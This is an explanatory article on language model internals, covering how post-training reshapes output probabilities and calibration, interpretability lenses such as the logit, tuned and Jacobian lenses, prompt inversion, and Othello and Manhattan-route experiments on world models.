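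The rest of the distribution contained better continuations. Drawing tokens at random instead raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups on GSM8K from 0% to 22%. Cutting off the end of the answer also raised the rate for some models. GLM-4.7 went from 1% to 55%, and its follow-ups often asked for the missing text. A model's single most likely message therefore leaves out much of what it predicts at user positions.

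### How rewards turn forecasts into choices

After supervised tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole reply, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this as changing the probabilities of individual tokens using rewards for whole replies. The resulting probabilities aren't meant to match how often tokens appear in any existing text.

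In the earlier example, A follows the prefix 70% of the time. If the reply is a single token, and A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the expected reward equals the probability the model gives A, so it is highest when that probability is 1. Under the training loss for text, the same output would have an infinite expected loss, because the model would give probability 0 to tokens that follow the prefix 30% of the time.

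In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best new probabilities follow a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.5, the probability of A rises from 0.7 to 0.945. If the grader rewards B instead, the probability of B rises from 0.3 to 0.76, although B still follows the prefix only 30% of the time in the original text. A reply that starts at zero probability stays at zero, which is why *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes the process as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution.

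Preference tuning, another common method, uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The goal isn't to match how often either reply appears in a body of text.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether post-trained models can produce a requested distribution. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

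GPT-4o's top two logits differed by 3.75 to more than 16 across the targets tested. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85, while a gap of 14 gives odds of 1.2 million to one. The model can write down the requested probabilities, but its probability distribution at the position where it makes the choice does not match them.

The team then compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five targets. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. A model that always chooses A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.30. All three base models averaged about 0.2, and all three failed on the two targets with five unequal options. Post-training increased the average distance by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, although it reduced Llama's distance on the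 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02.

In OLMo 2, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. More training alone does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code and other text scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203.

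Jang and colleagues argue that scoring one answer at a time rewards a model for repeating the best answer, not for varying its answers. But rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because public descriptions of the Mistral model mention only supervised tuning. The example replies used in that tuning may vary little for a given kind of request, so a model that predicts them accurately would already put most of its probability on one answer.

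### Calibration after post-training

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured calibration on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the answer position and sorted them into ten bands. The calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy in these bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. They tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template.

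| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Accuracy improved in all six models, but calibration got worse. Post-training itself caused most of the loss of calibration, and the template caused a little more.

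The team also showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked whether the answer was correct. The models gave "true" a probability 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. When they rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because the output still partly predicts how a conversation will continue, and assistants in example conversations seldom say that their last answer was wrong.

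Post-training can also make answers depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found this in the chat version of Llama 2, while the base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases.

The way developers score models encourages overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. In contrast, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) improved calibration by basing the reward on the model's token-level confidence, without loss of accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

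### Prediction or policy

Suppose a post-trained model gives "A" a probability of 0.95 at the start of its reply. This can be read as a prediction that about 95% of comparable replies in some body of text begin with "A", or as a policy under which the model outputs "A" 95% of the time. The policy reading is true by construction whenever the program draws from the unmodified probabilities, but whether the prediction reading is true depends on how the model was trained.

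For a base model, both readings apply, because it writes by drawing from its estimates of what comes next in text. Supervised tuning keeps the same loss, so the model's outputs in a reply can still be read as predictions of the example replies it was trained on. Training on rewards or preferences removes that link. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from the Mistral-7B family and found that the base model and the version with supervised tuning were fairly well calibrated, while the version with further preference tuning was much less well calibrated.

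How we interpret the distribution affects what counts as a mistake. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's wrong answer may be an accurate prediction of a text that contains a wrong answer, so researchers should not treat it as a failed attempt to be right. Post-training aims at successful replies, so it is fair to judge a post-trained model's answers by whether they are correct. Even then, if the model gives "A" a probability of 0.95, this may only mean that "A" was the answer most likely to earn a reward, not that it has a 95% chance of being correct.

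Inside a user's message, the policy reading has no practical use, because the program never chooses those tokens. The distribution can still be read as a prediction, but post-training usually doesn't grade that prediction and may have altered it. A base model is therefore the safer choice for measuring how predictable ordinary prose is. For messages typed to a chatbot, however, the results of Naous and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model can do better than a base model, and that a model trained on users' messages does better still.

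## What does a position hold between the token it read and its prediction?

In "the cat sat down", the vector at position 2 first encodes only "cat" and its place in the text, and eventually encodes a prediction of the next token in which "sat" should rank high. The vector has the same number of dimensions throughout, so old and new information have to share them.

Researchers who ask whether "cat" is still present after ten layers may mean any of three things:

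- "Cat" is readable through the output vocabulary if multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding, the matrix that normally produces the logits, puts "cat" near the top of the resulting list.
- A probe can decode "cat" if a small model, trained for this one purpose, can name the token from the hidden state.
- "Cat" is recoverable in principle if no other prefix gives exactly the same hidden state, so that someone with the model and enough computing time could work out which token was there.

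A probe can recover information from a vector that the unembedding can't decode. Suppose a layer rotated every vector by the same angle. A probe trained on the rotated vectors would work as well as one trained on the originals, but the unembedding would produce nonsense because it was trained on unrotated ones. A simple probe can also miss information that is present, just as an encrypted message can look like noise even though someone with the key can restore every letter.

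### The logit lens

The simplest way to look inside is to apply the unembedding too early. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and named the method the logit lens. For a hidden state *h* from any layer,

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · LN(*h*)),

where *U* is the unembedding and LN the usual rescaling. The formula leaves out all the remaining layers, so it gives the output the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so each position yields a series of 48 forecasts, and the last of them is the real one.

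GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into logits. Before the first layer, the lens therefore returns the input token with near-certainty. nostalgebraist expected the early layers to keep showing the input and the late layers to show the next token, with a gradual change in the middle.

The input token dropped from the top of the list after a single layer and rarely came back. The early layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses about the next token, and later layers refined the guesses. In a passage on GPT-3, the top guess after "an aut" was "oreceptor" in some of the inner layers and ended as "oregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", an early guess of "million" changed to a comma, but the text continued with "billion".

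This made copying hard to explain. In one test text, the sentence "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" was followed by "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last layers. The model must have kept some trace of the first "plasma" to repeat it, yet the lens seemed to show that the model discarded input tokens immediately.

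Part of the puzzle came from the measurement. nostalgebraist had plotted the KL divergence between each layer's forecast and the final one. It fell sharply after the first layer, as if the vector had jumped from the input most of the way to the output. After readers objected, nostalgebraist added a correction saying that KL divergence is not a distance, because it depends on which distribution comes first. For example, if one distribution gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.64 nats in one direction and 1.61 in the other. A large drop in divergence from the output therefore does not imply an equally large move away from the input.

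Measured against the input, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, in a vocabulary of 50,257 where a random token would rank around 25,000. The first "plasma" kept an especially high rank. nostalgebraist suggested that the model preserves rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that the first "G" and "PT" in the plotted passage were not well preserved. So GPT-2's inner layers rarely rank the input token first, but this doesn't show that the token is gone.

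### How the current token fades

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured the fading without using the output vocabulary. They trained six-layer transformers on news text and collected hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They sorted the hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors and calculated the mutual information between clusters and tokens, which measures how much a vector's cluster reveals about its token. It is high when each cluster contains only one kind of token and zero when the clusters are unrelated to the tokens.

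In the language model, information about the current token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token rose. A second method showed a similar pattern. For each hidden state of a word such as "is", the team checked whether the most similar hidden states also came from "is" or from easily confused words such as "are" and "was". In higher layers, the hidden states of these different words were more mixed together. The model also built up information about the grammatical structure of the words so far, then lost it as information about the coming words increased.

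The training objective causes this loss, since models of the same design behaved differently when trained for other tasks. A translation model, whose hidden states another network uses to write the translation, lost much less information about the current token. A masked language model, which fills in blanks, lost some of this information at first and regained it in the top two layers, where it has to predict the token at that position. Voita and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a hidden state in a language model must both lead to a good prediction at its own position and supply later positions with the information they need. The current token's identity matters less and less for the prediction at its own position.

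The decline was gradual here, while the logit lens on GPT-2 showed a sudden loss. The two results are compatible because clustering can detect any consistent trace of a token, while the lens detects only what the unembedding can decode. Clustering also discards detail, so the estimate is a minimum. The decline shows that the token's identity stops being one of the main differences between hidden states, but a probe trained on the full vectors could still recover it.

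### The tuned lens

Other models behave differently from GPT-2 under the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2. The input's absence from the inner layers is therefore a finding about GPT-2 under the logit lens, not about transformers in general.

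One reason for the failures is that a model's layers do not all encode information in the same way, so the unembedding decodes the earlier ones incorrectly. Another is that later layers may add a similar vector regardless of the text, and the logit lens omits it. As a result, the lens gives some tokens too much probability at every position. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

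The tuned lens repairs this with a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b* for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A* *h* + *b*)

Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only *A* and *b*, to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. The forecasts had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens and almost no systematic preference for particular tokens. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chatbot made from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

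Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used this tool in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to follow predictions through the layers of four open models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of those first guesses had changed by the last layer. Function words and punctuation settled earlier than nouns and verbs. The team concludes that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as they take in more context.

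The early guesses could come from the lens instead of the model. A lens that cannot use a hidden state, but is still trained to match the final output, does best by predicting common tokens for every input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant *b*, which is the same for every input. Gupta and colleagues report tests on their own models to confirm that the early readings reflect information in the hidden states.

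Their evidence is firmer for the middle layers, where they ran an experiment that needs no lens. They took a hidden state from a prompt that asked for "positive" or "negative" and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia-6.9B was processing a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens showed the permitted answers reaching the top ranks.

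### The Jacobian lens

Another drawback of a lens trained to predict the output is that it tends to show the output even at layers where the model has not yet computed it. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to get from Mars to the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from about two-fifths of the way through the layers and hid the intermediate step, Mars.

Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to show such steps. It translates a hidden state by its effects: if this vector changed slightly, which words would become more likely, here or later in the text? For a layer *l*,

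*J*ₗ = average over texts, *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t* of ∂*h*(last layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*)

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · LN(*J*ₗ *h*))

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final hidden state at position *t*′ for a small change in one number of the hidden state at position *t*. The team computed it as follows:

1. They ran the model on a text of 128 tokens and stored the hidden states.
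2. They worked out the slopes from every position *t* to itself and to every later position. The causal mask rules out any effect on earlier ones, which leaves 8,256 pairs of positions.
3. They averaged the slopes over the pairs and over 1,000 texts, which gave a single matrix for each layer.
4. To read a hidden state, they multiplied it by its layer's matrix and applied the unembedding, which gave a ranked list of tokens.

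In a single text, the slopes depend partly on how that text uses a concept. Averaging over many texts keeps the general tendency of a hidden state to lead to a word. *U* and LN are the same as in the logit lens, so replacing *J*ₗ with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives an equivalent description in which each word has its own direction at each layer. The word's score is the hidden state's inner product with that direction, divided by a scale that is the same for all words.

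An average slope can be very different from the slope of a line fitted to data, and the tuned lens learns something closer to the fitted line. Suppose a quantity *x* is either −1 or 1 and the rest of the model turns it into *x*³. The best line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The fitted line describes which outputs go with which inputs, while the slope describes what a small change in *x* would do. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes this distinction in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's invitation. A fitted map also includes everything that later layers typically compute from a concept. A very small change to the hidden state doesn't trigger that further computation, so the slopes stay closer to what the hidden state already contains.

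Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average slope equals the slope of the best linear fit if the hidden states follow a normal distribution. For example, both slopes are 3 for *x*³ when *x* is standard normal. Under this condition, the J-lens is the best linear estimate of the average final hidden state over this position and all later ones. In practice the match is imperfect, and in Qwen3-8B the error grew with the number of layers between the hidden state and the output.

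The same analysis shows that some positions count far more than others in the average. Most of the effect is on a position's own output or nearby outputs, or passes through a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. The lens showed intermediate concepts better when Yan and colleagues built it from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. Although the formula covers all later positions, the lens mostly reflects nearby ones.

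### Words that are neither input nor output

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way up, it listed words that fitted what the model was doing but were often neither in the input nor about to come next. In the last few layers, the list switched to the predicted next token.

The clearest cases come from prompts that gave the model a silent task. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on something else while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. They then read what the model held at the position of "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly".

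| Silent task | J-lens in the middle layers | J-lens in the final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on citrus fruits | "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine"; "orange" | "edly" |
| Work out 3² − 2 | "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" | "edly" |

The model copied the sentence as instructed, so its visible output gave no sign of the oranges or the sum. The output at "ook" showed only that the model could finish the word "crookedly".

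Words on the list can affect what the model writes. When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked high just before the answer. They replaced the part of each hidden state along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount along the "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby".

In a broader version of this test, they split the model's representation of a concept into a part made up of J-lens directions and the rest. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but it mattered most for what the model could name. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. In ordinary hidden states, too, J-lens words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation, so a list of them leaves most of the vector undescribed. Much of the rest seems to be about syntax and bookkeeping.

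Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew what intermediate word the model needed. They also compared how well each lens matched the model's next-token prediction.

| Lens | How it translates a hidden state | Finding the intermediate word | Matching the next-token forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | no translation | second | second in most layers |
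| Tuned lens | trained to match the output | worst | best |
| J-lens | average effect on outputs | best | worst in most layers |

The order reverses between the last two columns. The tuned lens is better for finding out how early a prediction settles, and the J-lens is better for seeing what led to it.

### Reactions to the user's message

The predictions inside a user's message are usually not graded in post-training or read afterwards, so the hidden states there are free for other purposes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-trained models use them to work on the assistant's side of the conversation, and tested this by applying the J-lens to a post-trained model and its base model.

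In one prompt, the user reported taking Tylenol and wrote that "all my pain is gone". The team read the position of "is", where the next word in the text is "gone". At a normal dose of 1,000 mg, the post-trained model's list included "safely", "safe" and "maximum". At 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, it included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's list included "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases.

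The team then wrote nine prompts in which a user mentioned a death in passing while asking for practical help. Both models replied sympathetically, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both during the reply. In the post-trained model, such words also ranked at or near the top while still processing the user's message, more so than in the base model. Prompts about hazards showed the same pattern.

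The sample was small, with nine prompts and one pair of models, and the difference was one of degree. Still, the difference suggests that the middle layers of a post-trained model hold an assessment of the user's message that does not show in the output at the same position. It does not settle whether a position holds material meant specifically for later words.

### Tests by others

An independent tester rebuilt the J-lens for GPT-2 small and medium and compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help.

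This counts less against the J-lens than it seems to, because Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness in Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The test did not look for intermediate words, and models with 124 million and 355 million parameters may compute few of them. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places further on, where its formula should give it an advantage, so it may be of little use in small models.

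Nanda accepts the paper's main claim that models store intermediate results in a shared form that many later computations can use. Nanda's team repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens built from just 25 texts. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. Swapping words had only a weak effect on what the model reported, and the tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the setup or because the model was less capable.

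The most instructive failure came from questions that require an intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could first find "France" and then "Paris". But the vectors for the two words may share a general French component. Swapping "France" for another country would then also shift "Paris" without any intermediate step. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, which fits this simpler explanation. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate worked better in the middle layers, and Nanda takes this as good evidence that the model does take the intermediate step.

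Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, so the J-lens can show some phrases as well as words. After a line that could have been prose or verse, the lens listed tokens for "what does it mean" at the line break, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. An English vocabulary has no single token for that phrase, so the lens could not have shown it in English. Even when concepts have their own tokens, the list doesn't show how they are related. It could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that eight is the number of legs a spider has.

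The noise in the early layers may mean that there is nothing for the lens to show yet, or that the lens can't read what is there. The growing error that Yan and colleagues measured makes the second explanation plausible. But Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of a real change in the model when they fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two countries' input vectors and measured the result without the lens. In the early layers, the hidden state shifted smoothly as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the way up, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

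### Recovering the whole input

We can look for words in a hidden state with a lens, but reconstructing the text that produced it is a stricter test of what it holds. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that much of the prompt can be recovered even from the visible output at the last position. A second model, trained to reconstruct prompts from Llama 2 7B's full list of next-token probabilities, recovered 27% of them exactly. The method works because the low probabilities also carry information. Two prompts may produce the same top prediction but slightly different probabilities for thousands of unlikely tokens.

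One later method reconstructs prompts from the text of a model's replies alone. Another, which Murtaza Nazir and colleagues published in 2025, combines the probabilities from several steps of writing. In one test, it raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%.

Also in 2025, Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a prefix can in principle be recovered from the hidden state at its last position, because two different prefixes almost never produce the same hidden state there. The difference between the two hidden states varies smoothly with the model's weights, and for some weights it is not zero. For the kind of function that transformers compute, this means the difference can be zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Randomly initialized weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and ordinary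 training steps do not move them into it. The team also compared billions of pairs of hidden states from six models and found no identical pairs.

Their method for recovering a text relies on the causal mask. The hidden state at position 1 depends only on token 1, so one can try every token in the vocabulary until one produces that hidden state. With token 1 known, the same search finds token 2 from the hidden state at position 2, and so on through the text. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials, whereas trying every possible text would take 50,000¹⁰⁰. The search requires the hidden state at each position and the model itself, which computes the candidate states.

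The model may not use the information that can be recovered from a hidden state. The proof counts two hidden states as different even if the difference is too small to affect any later layer. It also applies to a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Similarly, a probe's success at naming the current token may reflect a lack of processing. Voita and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes identified input words better in untrained recurrent networks, an older design, than in trained ones. Training makes a network discard details that don't help its predictions.

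To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes, as in the swap of soccer for rugby. A lens can also fail to list information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model followed the grammar and answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the model again followed the grammar, and this time adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

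## Does the model track what the text describes, or only the next token?

Consider two beginnings of a story:

- Ann put the key in the drawer and went to
- Ann put the key in the vase and went to

The next word is probably "bed", "work" or "the" in both, so a good model's outputs at "to" are almost identical. They should differ later, if the story reaches "In the morning she took the key out of the". The key's location is part of the text's underlying state, meaning the facts that determine how the text can continue.

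If a model tracks the underlying state, its predictions agree after any two prefixes that lead to the same state, however the text continues. After prefixes that lead to different states, its predictions differ wherever the possible continuations differ. A model that only predicts the next token could fail both conditions and still give a perfect output at "to".

### The same output with a different future

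Suppose a source emits bits in groups of three, and the reader knows where each group starts. The first two bits are random, and the third is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The source therefore emits 000, 011, 101 and 110 equally often.

| Prefix | Correct probability of a 1 next | Best guess without the first bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
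| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the first bit, the correct output is 50/50 whatever the bit was, so the output at position 1 can't show whether the model has kept the bit. The output at position 2 can, because the surprisal of the third bit is zero if the model has kept the first bit and 0.693 nats if it has lost it.

Even at position 2, one correct output proves little. A model that repeats the first bit is right after 00 and 10 but wrong after 01 and 11, so testing all four prefixes rules out this shortcut.

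A model's outputs after every prefix are much stronger evidence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider sources with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that a model generates exactly the legal sequences if and only if, after every legal prefix, it gives a positive probability to every legal next token and to no others. The proof works because a sequence is legal when each of its steps is legal. Similarly, by the chain rule, a model that gives exactly the right next-token probabilities after every prefix also gives the right probability to every possible continuation.

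Outputs that are almost always right don't guarantee that the model tracks what the text describes. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of board positions, even though its output doesn't depend on the moves. A test can reveal this failure only if it continues the game until a column fills up.

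### A board recovered from a list of moves

The best-known experiments on this question use Othello, a game played on 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the discs' colors to know which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on records of 20 million random legal Othello games. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can place discs, and it was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team chose one of the four possible opening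 moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. A two-layer probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares after layer 7, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, had error rates above 20% in every layer.

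In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got much better results from linear probes by labeling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Their probes read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The two sets of labels contain the same information, because Black plays at odd positions and White at even ones. But to work out a disc's color from its owner, a probe has to combine ownership with whether the position is odd or even. This is another exclusive-or, which a weighted sum of the two facts cannot compute.

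Both teams also tested whether the model uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the hidden states until their probe read a different color on one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar average, 0.10 errors, by simply adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

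The model's internal representation of the board does not explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT sometimes found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the probes needed to read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But editing the board representation also changed the predictions in late games, with 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use the board there as well.

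The finding extends to other model designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and that the models learned similar features.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

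Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that needs only a model's outputs. They built it from the two conditions for tracking:

1. For compression, they choose one state and two prefixes that lead to it. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
2. For distinction, they choose two states and a prefix for each. The model should allow the continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other.

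They applied it to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each text gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One transformer trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third on random walks. The state was the current intersection and the destination.

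| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns of results suggest that all three models had learned the map. Without detours, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. In the last column, the program introduced detours by replacing each turn with another legal one 10% of the time. The first two models nearly always failed to recover, although a valid route to the destination still existed.

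The compression test shows why longer continuations matter. The random-walk model scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn after two prefixes, but 50% when it compared full continuations.

The full test is strict. The team sampled 30 continuations after one prefix and counted a failure if any turn in any of them had a probability below 1% after the other prefix. With 50 turns per continuation, there would be 1,500 checks, and a model that made a random error on one turn in 2,000 would fail the test about half the time.

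But random slips don't seem to be the whole explanation. The team reconstructed a street map from routes that the random-walk model generated, adding a new street only when a route made no sense on the real map. The resulting map had streets whose directions contradicted their labels and flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors inserted at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

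The low distinction scores of the other two models are harder to interpret. The test requires them to allow every legal turn, but a model trained on shortest routes should give a pointless detour almost no probability. Their low scores may therefore partly reflect accurate prediction of the training routes. The random-walk model is a fairer test because its training routes included all kinds of legal turns.

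The same issue arises in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two models from Li and colleagues, the one trained on random games and another trained on about 112,000 championship games. The random-game model scored 98% on compression and 100% on distinction recall. The championship model scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, although its top move was legal about 95% of the time. When 10% of its moves were replaced with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal throughout, compared with 97% for the random-game model.

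Some of that difference may come from the training games rather than poor tracking. In a championship game, the order of the moves is evidence about the players, so two move orders that reach the same board can justify different predictions. The state a model should track therefore includes more than the board. But the probe results also indicate that the championship model represented the board less accurately. Li and colleagues' best probe misread 9.4% of its squares, against 1.7% for the random-game model.

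### Boards that share the same legal moves

Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. If the players choose at random among legal moves, the correct next-token output is the same for both boards, as it is after either first bit in the exclusive-or example. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models tend to treat such boards as the same when they learn a new task.

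They made 100 small datasets. For each, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the model on 100 labeled prefixes. They then looked at the labels the 100 resulting models gave to other prefixes. If a model generalizes by board, two move orders that lead to the same board should get the same label each time, and different boards should get unrelated labels.

On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71, so the training had not helped on this measure. For telling different boards apart, the trained model scored 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when their legal moves differed. The four other kinds of network in the study showed the same pattern.

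In another test, the team fine-tuned models to write out the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, so the models had recovered enough of the board to find the next move.

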